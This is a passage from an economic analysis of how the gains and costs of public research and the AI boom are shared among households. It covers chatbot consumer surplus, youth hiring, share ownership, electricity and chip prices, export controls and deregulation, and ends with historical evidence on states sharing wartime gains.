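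In *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains*, Fieldhouse and Mertens give the usual reason to expect a wider benefit, which is that wages should rise when workers produce more per hour. They assume this link without testing it, though typical American pay has grown more slowly than productivity since 1973.

The estimates imply a modest gain for a household if the link holds. Suppose a household with an income of $80,000 pays for government research in proportion to its income. It would pay $48 toward a 1 percent increase in the research stock, plus about $8 a year to replace research that becomes outdated. If its income rose as fast as national output, it would eventually gain $88 a year. If all the extra output became profit and the household owned no shares, it would pay the same amount and gain nothing.

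Researchers gain sooner than other workers. A larger research budget immediately creates demand for scientists and engineers, but the number of new doctorates takes seven or eight years to rise. Other households wait for better products or higher pay, and someone who is 60 when Congress approves the money may have retired before either arrives.

### Gains that cross borders

Foreigners benefit from American research too. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of budget changes to follow productivity in 69 other countries from 1980 to 2019. When the United States increased its research funding by an amount equal to 1 percent of the federal research stock, productivity abroad was about 1 percent higher 12 years later.

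The effect was largest outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It peaked at about 1.8 percent there, more than twice the peak among the OECD's long-standing members. This is surprising if countries need their own scientists to make use of foreign discoveries. De Souza and colleagues suggest that poorer countries benefit by importing better machines, medicines and software. They can also skip older technology, as people did when they bought mobile phones in places that never had many landlines.

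Weighting each group of countries by the size of its economy, they calculate that the United States keeps between 45 and 57 percent of the productivity gains from its civilian research. The lower figure uses recent data, in which poorer countries produce a larger share of the world's output. The true share may be smaller, because the calculation leaves out many countries, including most oil exporters and the former Soviet bloc.

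These numbers are less certain than a sample of 69 countries suggests. All 69 experienced the same American budget changes in the same years, so they aren't 69 separate tests, and the published margins of error don't fully account for this. The data also begin in 1980, after the race to the Moon had ended.

Even so, large foreign gains make it hard to call the economic results of research a national prize. Suppose a research programme adds $100 billion to world output, of which the United States keeps $50 billion and its main rival receives $15 billion. Americans are $50 billion better off, but their country has moved only $35 billion further ahead of its rival, which paid nothing.

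Americans have no economic reason to regret this. The return of 140 to 210 percent counts only the gains inside the United States, so civilian research would be a good investment for the country even if foreigners gained just as much. A government that cares mainly about its rank has more reason to worry. Moretti and colleagues found that when one country's government put more money into an industry's research, companies in the same industry abroad also spent more on research. An American programme meant to leave a rival behind might therefore lead the rival's companies to do more research.

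Governments can try to keep more of the benefit at home through secrecy, export controls or limits on foreign researchers. De Souza and colleagues found that defence research, much of which is secret, had a smaller effect abroad, and that this effect disappeared after about 13 years. But defence research had no clear lasting effect on American productivity either. Households that hope for cheaper medicine or better pay seem likely to gain more from open civilian research. Secrecy makes more sense when a rival might use the discovery as a weapon.

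## Who has received the gains from AI so far

The clearest beneficiaries of AI so far are people who use chatbots free or cheaply and people who own shares in the companies behind them. Chatbot users live all over the world, while most of the shares belong to wealthy households, many of them American. There is less evidence that AI has raised wages or lowered prices.

### What free chatbots are worth

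Most people pay nothing for AI tools, so company revenue is a poor guide to how much users benefit. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates consumer surplus from a March 2026 survey of about 1,900 American users. The researchers asked each user whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum of money, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, they calculated that the average user would want $124.50 a month, or about $172 billion a year across roughly 115 million users.

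Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raises the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from new users. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes two of the same economists, who put the figure at $97 billion for 2024.

The typical user gains much less than the average because a few people value AI very highly. Half of users would have given up AI for about $11 a month, or roughly $140 a year. Heavy users value AI the most. Income makes little difference to how much people value it, and a college degree makes no detectable difference.

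The total could be too high, because respondents were answering a hypothetical question and people who join online surveys may be unusually keen on technology. It could also be too low, because 12 percent refused even $500 and the calculation counts no valuation above that. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses households' browsing records instead of survey answers. It multiplies the value of the time a household spends on an online activity by the improvement that ChatGPT brings. A family that spends ten hours a month on online errands, values each hour at $20 and gets 5 percent more done with ChatGPT would gain about $10 a month.

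AI companies have received far less from consumers than consumers say the tools are worth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with a July 2025 forecast of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for that year, which leaves out what businesses pay. Still, the pattern resembles Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept only a small part of the value of earlier inventions.

The $183 billion is the value to Americans of having AI at all, not the added value of American companies leading. People in Toronto or Lyon can use the same free chatbots. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI about equally, and using several tools didn't raise the value, which suggests that one can usually replace another. If Americans had to switch to a slightly worse foreign model, the median user would probably lose only part of that $11 a month.

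### Use at work, productivity and prices

In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent said they used it daily. Experiments have found large gains from AI on particular tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites an experiment in which professionals finished writing tasks 40 percent faster with ChatGPT, and a workplace study in which customer-support agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour.

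Gains for whole companies are smaller. If writing takes a tenth of an employee's week, doing it in 40 percent less time saves 4 percent of the week, and the company gains only if the employee does something useful with that time. In a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, reported by economists in February 2026, more than 80 percent had seen no change in productivity over three years. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

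The results are similar in France, where 67 percent of firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI early in 2026, according to Genre and Parpais (2026), economists at the Banque de France. Of those users, 31 percent had already seen productivity gains. Firms expected larger gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment, but they didn't expect to cut their selling prices much. If they are right, customers will have to wait for significantly lower prices, unless competition forces firms to cut them sooner.

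### Who owns the shares

About 58 percent of American families owned shares in 2022, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, but most of them owned little, according to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances. The table below shows roughly how share ownership was divided in 2024, based on the Federal Reserve's distributional accounts, which leave out workplace pension plans. The last column applies that division to a $1,000 billion rise in the value of the shares that American households own.

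| Households, by wealth | Share of all stock | Gain per household |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50% | About $380,000 |
| Next 9% | 37% | About $31,000 |
| Next 40% | 12% | About $2,300 |
| Poorer half | 1% | About $150 |

Ownership of AI companies has probably been even more unequal. For most of the boom, ordinary savers couldn't buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, which belonged to their founders, employees and large investors. Some of the gains also went abroad, since foreigners, including Norwegians through their state fund, own nearly a fifth of American shares.

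The same division means that the wealthy lose most when share prices fall. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reported that on 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy index, was about 12 percent below its October record.

But a crash can also hurt people who own no shares. Furman told the Harvard Gazette that investors have bet trillions of dollars that AI will raise productivity and that companies will be able to profit from it. If either assumption proves wrong, he expects a long fall in share prices and trouble in the credit system, though nothing like the financial crisis of 2008. A worker who builds data centres could lose her job in such a slump without having gained from the boom. The second assumption could fail if competition pushed down the price of AI, which would hurt investors but help households that buy it.

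### Fewer openings for young workers

Researchers have not found mass unemployment caused by AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from the American company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

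Between 2022 and 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The firms mainly hired fewer young people, rather than losing more of them, and changed base pay little.

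Economists at the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris found something similar in October 2026 using French administrative records. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that from November 2022 to March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* equates this to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year.

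The French number isn't directly comparable with the American 19 percent, because it measures hires rather than jobs. Departures fell too, with 23 percent fewer permanent contracts ending among young people in the most exposed occupations, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés*. Suppose a bank has 100 young employees, and 30 leave and 30 join in a normal year. If hires fall by 28 percent and departures by 23 percent, the bank still has about 98 young employees at the end of the year. More of its existing employees stay, but it hires eight or nine fewer applicants than in a normal year.

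The French workers most exposed to AI are often not highly paid. Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* describes a follow-up study in which the same team asked an AI model to rate how well AI could perform the skills each occupation requires. In business administration, clerical staff earn an average of 13.1 euros an hour after social contributions and have an exposure score of 96 out of 100, while managers earn 29.7 euros and score 73. These scores don't measure what employers have done with AI.

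The pattern is different in Canada, where the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4 to 3.3 percent) than in the jobs that AI could most easily take over (from 3.2 to 3 percent). These figures come from a study that Statistics Canada published in November 2026, which used labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. If AI were the main cause of the decline, hiring should have fallen more in the exposed jobs. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, pointed instead to American tariffs, rapid population growth and companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic.

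The Bank of Canada found more reason than Statistics Canada did to suspect that AI has made work harder to find. Since 2019, unemployed Canadians have had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, although workers in both groups have lost or left their jobs at similar rates. The two agencies' results may differ because the bank's comparison starts before the pandemic and its measure of hiring covers only unemployed people.

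The largest estimate of missing jobs uses the weakest method. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, Gina Raimondo's retraining organisation. The report's researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment and found that the United States now has about 31.9 million such jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend predicted. But AI would explain none of this shortfall if, even without it, annual growth since 2019 would have been about two-thirds of a percentage point below the trend. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation support RAISE US, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'de yapay zeka kaynaklı istihdam kaybı rekor seviyeye ulaştı*,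 so it has an interest in presenting retraining as the remedy, though not obviously in a high estimate of job losses.

Any slowdown hurts young workers first, because companies stop hiring before they dismiss people, so the age gap alone doesn't identify AI as the cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found stronger evidence in how people use AI. The declines were in occupations where people mostly use it to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where people use it to support their own work. The gap remained after they excluded technology firms and accounted for interest rates and remote work, but it shrank when they accounted for education. National surveys also show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. The French economists measured companies' AI use only in early 2026, long after hiring had begun to fall. AI probably explains some of the missing openings in the United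 States and France, but nobody can yet say how many.

### Leading countries and countries that mainly use AI

There is little sign that Americans use AI more, pay less for it or are better protected from its effects on jobs than people in countries without leading models. A national lead that helped households directly should produce at least one of these advantages.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated the share of working-age people who used AI in the second half of 2025, largely from data on Microsoft's own products. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64 percent and Singapore second with 61 percent. France had 44 percent, and the United States came 24th with 28 percent. The percentages are doubtful, since the survey data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used put American adoption at 56 percent late that year. The ranking is more useful, because Microsoft used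 the same method for every country.

Figures for businesses are harder to compare. About a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau data cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), but most American businesses are very small, and the French figure of 67 percent leaves out firms with fewer than 20 employees. Countries with equal access to American models also differ widely, and those differences don't come from having developed the leading models. *Entreprises françaises* (Mouabbi and Stumpner, 2026) reports that in a survey of twelve euro-area countries, French firms lagged well behind their peers, even allowing for size and industry. French managers were more likely than others to mention data, privacy and ethics as obstacles. The Banque de France (2026) analysis also suggests that the gaps between countries may grow, since firms in countries that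 have invested more in AI plan to keep doing so.

American households don't reliably pay less either. OpenAI launched its low-cost ChatGPT Go subscription in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month (less than $5), and in the United States in January 2026 at $8 a month. Software companies often charge less in poorer countries because serving another customer costs them little, and they would rather sell at a low price than not sell at all.

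Researchers have found that hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen in both the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Gizmodo reports that the Irish government concluded AI has affected employment in Ireland mainly through hiring. The ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market* suggests that the effects on jobs probably became visible earlier in the United States because American firms adopted AI early and can change their workforces more easily. A lead in AI may therefore bring the disruption sooner, along with the benefits.

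The United States stands out for its investment. Insee (2026), France's statistics office, attributes a third of American growth in 2025 to business investment in digital services and infrastructure. Building data centres employs electricians and construction workers in the United States, a benefit France does not get from using chatbots. However, much of the money pays for imported chips, and some of the workers would otherwise have built something else. Furman sees large effects on demand so far, but not on productivity, which would have to rise for incomes to stay higher after the building stops.

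The lead also creates some highly paid jobs. The leading labs employ thousands of people in a country with about 160 million workers, so few households benefit directly. Many more may benefit through taxes. In November 2025 California's Legislative Analyst's Office attributed a surge in the state's income tax revenue to enthusiasm for AI, which had raised share prices and pay at technology companies. A family in Fresno with no investments can benefit from this revenue through better schools. The office also warned that the money could disappear if the stock market fell.

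Federal tax revenue will take longer to arrive because a law passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they start using it. At the 21 percent corporate rate, $10 billion of new chips can cut a profitable company's tax bill by $2.1 billion that year, although its deductions will be smaller in later years.

Americans as a group have gained something from being home to the leading AI companies, mostly through shares, construction and taxes. No one has shown that the lead has made the median American household better off than it would have been if the same AI had come from abroad.

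### When access disappears

A country that depends on foreign AI can lose access to it. On 12 June 2026 the American government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Such an interruption matters little to a person who uses AI to plan meals. Other companies' models remained available, and even losing every AI tool for 19 days would cost the median American user about $7, at $11 a month.

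A business can lose much more. Suppose a French insurer saves 1 million euros a month by using an American model to process claims, and would need three months to replace the model. If there is a 10 percent chance each year of losing access for that long, the expected loss is 300,000 euros a year. The insurer could reduce that loss by testing a second supplier in advance or keeping a downloadable model in reserve. Hospitals, banks and armed forces have more reason to worry, especially if a foreign government might cut them off during a dispute.

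Secure access is therefore an advantage of having leading companies at home, though an imperfect one. American users can also lose a model if their government orders a company to withdraw it, but they can vote against that government and challenge it in its courts, which customers in other countries mostly can't do.

### What would change the division

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) model how income from AI divides among workers. Some workers do tasks that AI can take over, such as routine coding. Others, such as machine-learning engineers, can help build AI or work elsewhere. The rest, including nurses and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it. As AI improves and becomes cheaper, workers whose tasks it can do have to accept lower pay to compete with it. Those who can build AI earn more because every other industry has to match what AI companies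 offer them. Everyone else's pay rises in line with the economy.

The results below come from the model's equations, assuming that the three groups are equally large and equally important in making other goods, and that builders and replaceable workers contribute equally to making AI. AI productivity then rises by 50% from the point where AI first becomes worth using.

| Workers | Pay before | Pay after | After a 24% tax on builders |
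|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable by AI | $60,000 | $38,900 | $60,000 |
| Builders of AI | $60,000 | $87,600 | $66,600 |
| Everyone else | $60,000 | $63,300 | $63,300 |

In the model, average pay rises by 5.5 percent, but a third of workers lose more than a third of their income unless the government intervenes. A tax on builders leaves nobody worse off than before. Builders make up far less than a third of the real workforce, so the actual numbers would differ. The model also assumes that taxing builders doesn't make them work less.

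In Jackson and Kanik's model, when companies compete to sell AI, its price falls to its cost and owners receive no extra profit. If one company controls AI, it charges more and sells less. Replaceable workers then lose less pay, but the economy grows less and the company keeps part of the gain. At first, the company's profits are too small to compensate the workers who lose, so a government would also have to tax builders. Later, a tax on profits alone would be enough.

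Paying the people whose work trains AI may not help users. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a single platform that sells AI-generated content in competition with writers or artists. When the platform pays creators for their data, they charge more for their own work, and some buyers switch to AI. A reader who would pay up to $7 for an article gains $1 when it costs $6. If the price rises to $8, she buys an AI version instead, and the platform charges her the most she will pay for it, so she gains nothing. Total value goes up, but users receive less of it. Competing platforms would probably leave more for users, since none could charge as much.

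National borders matter most for taxes. When the people who build AI and the dominant company are in California, the American government can tax them to support an office worker in Ohio whose pay has fallen. France can't easily do the same for an office worker in Lille, because it can't tax most of that income. It can tax sales of AI, but French buyers might bear much of the tax through higher prices. For workers whom AI replaces, the power to tax this income could become the most valuable part of a national lead, if their government collects the money and spends it on them.

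## What the AI competition costs households

The AI competition raises ordinary citizens' electricity bills, their taxes, and the prices of phones and computers, and it sometimes weakens their legal protection. Some of these effects come from competitive mobilisation, in which a country redirects its money, labour and rules towards winning a race. The rest would occur without a rival country, because companies build data centres to serve paying customers. Ireland isn't competing for world leadership in AI, yet data centres used about 22 percent of its electricity in 2024.

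### From a data centre to a household's bill

PJM runs the largest electricity grid in the United States, covering 13 states and Washington, D.C. It holds auctions, normally three years ahead, to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks, and customers fund these payments through capacity charges. Every winning plant gets the same price, so a little extra demand can raise the cost of all the capacity that existing customers need. If they need 100 units at $30 each, they pay $3,000. If a data centre needs 5 more units and the price rises to $270, the existing customers pay $27,000 for the same 100 units.

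The price in PJM's capacity auction rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi et al., 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator. In the July 2026 auction it was $325, the most that a temporary cap allowed. High prices are meant to attract new power plants, but slow permitting and equipment shortages have delayed construction. Lahvis and colleagues point out that most of the extra money has gone to the owners of existing plants.

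Joseph Bowring, who leads the independent monitor of PJM's markets, told Utility Dive that data centres caused $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions. Customers are partly paying for forecast demand, since the monitor estimates that data centres not yet built accounted for $6.2 billion of the charges in the December 2025 auction. Customers actually pay less than the auction totals because some suppliers own power plants or have separate contracts (PJM, 2026). *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, attributes about half of the first big price jump to growing demand, mainly from data centres, and the rest to changes such as new market rules and plant closures.

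New power lines also add to household bills. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* describes a Cornell University study of four large grids, which found that spending on grid infrastructure rose from $2 billion in 2020 to $34.2 billion in 2025. Data centres caused $8.25 billion of the 2025 spending but paid only $3.12 billion of that, according to Kantra's *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*. Grid operators often divide the cost of new lines according to past electricity use, so a data centre that hasn't opened has no record of use on which to base its share.

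Households caused about $3.5 billion of the spending but paid more than $16 billion. Data centres account for at most $5.1 billion of that $12.5 billion gap, because that is all they left for other customers to pay. The burden was heaviest in rural areas, where people use AI less. The share of households spending more than 6 percent of their income on energy rose 76 percent more there than in cities.

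The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state agency that represents residential customers, estimates in *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices* that the two auctions after the 2024/25 delivery year added $20.81 a month to the bill of a western Maryland household that buys its power from Potomac Edison. If data centres caused half of the increase, as E3 estimates for the first and larger jump, their share is about $10.40. The agency also expects power lines for data centres to cost the average residential customer $345 over ten years, or $2.88 a month. Together these come to $13.28 a month, or about $159 a year. The agency calls its bill estimates rough, and it is fighting the charges before federal regulators. However, the total leaves out any rise in the price of the electricity itself.

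### Why studies of electricity prices disagree

Maryland's experience isn't typical of the country. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) found that between 2015 and 2024, each 10 percent increase in data centre capacity lowered residential electricity rates by about 0.4 percent. Watten and Blanford work for EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities largely fund.

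A grid has large fixed costs, which more customers can share. If a grid costs $100 million a year and delivers 1 billion kilowatt-hours, the cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 200 million kilowatt-hours and adds only $5 million a year in equipment costs, the cost falls to 8.75 cents.

Companies may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make data centres look better for electricity prices than they are. To avoid this bias, Watten and colleagues used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centres would be built, because fibre-optic cables tend to follow highways. The method works only if, after adjusting for population and economic output, those plans affect today's electricity prices only through data centres.

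Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, reached the opposite conclusion for 2010 to 2024. They linked the arrival of data centres to the prices of individual utilities and found that residential rates rose by 2.1 percent, or about $3 on a monthly bill of $150. Prices rose less where data centres made better use of existing equipment, which fits Watten and colleagues' explanation.

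A Harvard and University of Pennsylvania study of 42 utilities from 2020 to 2025 found that data centers raised residential prices slightly, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. The increase was $1.70 per 1,000 kilowatt-hours, about 4 percent of the total rise. Utilities have also spent heavily on replacing old equipment and protecting lines from storms. A Columbia University review, funded in part by Google's charitable arm, considers such causes more important so far, according to T&D World's *Load Growth Is Only One Piece of the Electricity Price Puzzle*. Both studies stop before PJM's capacity charges jumped in June 2025.

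Household electricity bills could rise further over the next few years. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled what would happen if companies built all 371 data centres announced in Texas by 2030. In their main case, households paid an extra 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in summer, or about $25 a month for a family using 1,500 kilowatt-hours. About two-thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and the rest from the cost of power lines. Letting companies build gas plants beside the data centres reduced the increase to 0.92 cents. Many of the announced projects may never open, which would also make the increase smaller.

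Seven technology companies signed a pledge at the White House in March 2026 to protect households from these costs. Bowring thinks they can't keep it under PJM's current rules, because data centres and households buy capacity in the same auction. In July PJM proposed leaving new data centres out of the auction unless they brought their own supply. Those that didn't would have to accept less reliable service.

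None of these studies separates the effect of rivalry with China from that of commercial demand. Rivalry would cost the Maryland household about $16 a year if it caused a tenth of the growth in data centres, and $80 if it caused half.

### Memory chips, phones and computers

AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, which manufacturers make in the same factories as memory for phones and laptops. Fast memory takes up about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte, according to the American manufacturer Micron. Data-centre companies also pay more, so manufacturers serve them first. AI orders and long-term contracts now take up roughly half of available capacity, according to forecasts by the research firm IDC, reported in December in Mediasat's *IDC* (2026).

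| IDC's figures | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped worldwide | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average phone price | About $455 | $586 | $682 |
| Computers shipped worldwide | About 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

IDC also expects the average computer to cost 15.7 percent more in 2027 than in 2026.

The rise in the average phone price overstates how much more a typical buyer will pay, because cheap phones are disappearing. If a shop sells one phone for $100 and another for $500, the average is $300. If it stops selling the cheap one, the average becomes $500, although neither price has changed. IDC expects the major brands to raise their prices by 10 to 30 percent, so a family replacing two $400 phones might pay an extra $80 to $240.

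People who can't afford a $400 phone lose more. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027 (Bez Kabli, *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million*, 2026). It expects total phone shipments in 2027 to fall by 20.1 percent in the Middle East and Africa but by only 3 percent in the United States. Some of the heaviest costs of the AI boom may therefore fall on poor households in countries outside the race.

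These forecasts have changed quickly. Lamba's *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge* reported that in February IDC expected phone sales to recover slightly in 2027. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects a fall of 6 percent that year, about half of IDC's current figure.

Commercial demand could have caused most of this shortage by itself. But American export controls have also kept advanced equipment from Chinese memory makers, which might otherwise have supplied more chips for cheap phones, though nobody knows how many more.

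### What export controls cost

Export controls are easier to attribute to rivalry, since chipmakers rarely choose to give up sales. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Part of the reason, according to Transformer, was a belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers lost a total of about $130 billion in share value. They also became less profitable, employed fewer people, and didn't find enough new customers elsewhere to make up for the lost business. The drop in share value equals about $1,000 per American household, but wealthy shareholders bore most of it. In 2025 Nvidia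 wrote off $4.5 billion after the government restricted sales of a chip it had designed for China.

The competition has also been expensive for Chinese companies and their customers. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30 percent in 2021, after American controls cut off its supply of advanced phone chips and it sold its budget brand, Honor. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, charged 40 to 50 percent more than its Taiwanese rival TSMC for comparable advanced chips.

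In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls, China retaliated by banning exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and fibre optics. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a total ban would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about $25 per household. China suspended the ban in November 2025. That autumn it also blocked exports by Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, after the Dutch government took control of the company. Honda had to stop production at a plant in Mexico and reduce it in the United States and Canada.

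Defenders of the controls think they keep advanced AI out of the hands of China's armed forces and give democracies time to prepare. Even a small gain in safety could justify the expense. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, so lowering the probability of such a war by 1.3 percentage points would be worth about $130 billion. But controls could also make war more likely if Beijing saw Taiwan's chip factories as its only way to catch up. No one can measure either effect well enough to say whether the controls are worth their cost.

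### Tax breaks for data centres

Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, exempts them from sales tax on servers and other equipment. The exemption cost the state $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the legislature's audit commission, or about $280 per household. The commission estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in Virginia, but most of the benefit came from construction. A typical data centre employs about 50 people once it opens.

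Other states have found such tax breaks hard to budget for. Texas raised its estimate of the 2025 cost from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years, according to Good Jobs First, a group critical of corporate subsidies.

The Cornell study estimated that California gained $180 in workers' income for each dollar of incentives, while Virginia gained $2. California offers few incentives, so its high ratio mostly suggests that some data centres will come without them. Local governments can do better than states. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres provide nearly a third of local revenue, which helps pay for schools and keeps other taxes down.

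States that offer tax breaks for data centers are mainly competing with one another. If a tax break persuades a company to build in Ohio instead of Indiana, the United States gains no computing power and collects less tax. Rivalry with China played a larger part in the CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside $39 billion in grants for semiconductor factories, or roughly $300 per household. Congress also wanted to depend less on Taiwan for chips, so not all of that money is a cost of the AI race.

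### Rules dropped or blocked

The Trump administration has cited the race as a reason to remove or prevent several kinds of regulation. Arbel and Tokson describe the first three measures below.

| Measure | What the government did | What protection people lost or kept |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order on AI safety | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Developers of the most powerful models no longer had to report safety tests to Washington |
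| Federal guidance on AI risks | The Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change | The guidance was voluntary, so nobody lost a legal right |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation | The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 | State laws stayed in force |
| Existing state AI laws | In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge them in court | The laws apply unless a court or Congress overrides them |
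| Environmental reviews of data centres | Trump ordered faster permits in July 2025 | Neighbours may have less opportunity to object |

Americans have kept more protection than the administration's language suggests. Laws against fraud, discrimination and dangerous products still apply when a company uses AI. A California law signed in September 2025 replaces part of what Biden's order had provided by requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

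It is hard to say how much the rivalry with China contributed to this deregulation. Technology companies would have opposed many of the rules anyway, and a Republican president might have revoked Biden's order without mentioning China. No one can yet count the injuries or losses that the missing safety reports would have prevented. Officials could have learned about a dangerous model from the reports, but the reporting requirement didn't give them the power to stop its release.

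### The cost of going slower

Supporters of light regulation point out that delay can hurt people too. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars could eventually prevent a quarter of those deaths, each year of needless delay would lead to about 10,000 preventable deaths. Different rules in 50 states can also burden a small company more than Google, which can afford lawyers in every state.

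This is a good reason to avoid rules that cost more than they are worth, but the reason would be just as strong if China had no AI industry. It also gives governments no reason to skip the weighing of costs and benefits that Arbel and Tokson recommend.

Rushing a technology can also delay it. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car hit her. California suspended the company's permits, partly because Cruise had not been open with regulators about what happened. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

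## When states share their gains: evidence from war and resource wealth

A household that pays for a race through its bills and taxes may get little back unless its government passes on some of the country's gains. Governments sometimes share these gains because voters and officials think it is fair. Rulers have also had to share them with people whose work, taxes and military service they needed.

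### What rulers needed from their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them. A government funded by taxes on wages collects more when people are healthy and educated. One that needs a large army has to keep recruits and their families reasonably loyal. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on their neighbours.

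Rulers may also share their gains to prevent a revolt. A king who faces an angry crowd can promise cheap bread, but he can break the promise once the crowd goes home. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that elites gave people the vote to make such promises credible, since voters can defend their gains without rioting again. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on why capitalism survives, uses this idea and cites a study of Europe from 1820 to 1938, in which governments tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution was high.

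A state that depends on its people doesn't necessarily give them a good life. The Soviet Union needed millions of soldiers and workers, yet its households stayed far poorer than American ones.

### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, Scheve and Stasavage compare two centuries of tax rates in 20 countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America. Their main measure is the top rate, which applies to the last dollar of the highest incomes.

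The First World War provides their clearest comparison. *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of their book, reports that the average top rate of income tax rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920 in countries that mobilised mass armies. In countries that didn't, it rose from 10 to 17 percent. The increase was 52 percentage points larger in the countries that mobilised.

Giving all men the vote made surprisingly little difference to top tax rates. In 1900 the average top rate was lower in countries where all men could vote than in other countries, and rates didn't rise significantly in the ten years after a country gave all men the vote. Hemel points out that Scheve and Stasavage didn't test the effect of women's suffrage, which other researchers have linked to redistribution.

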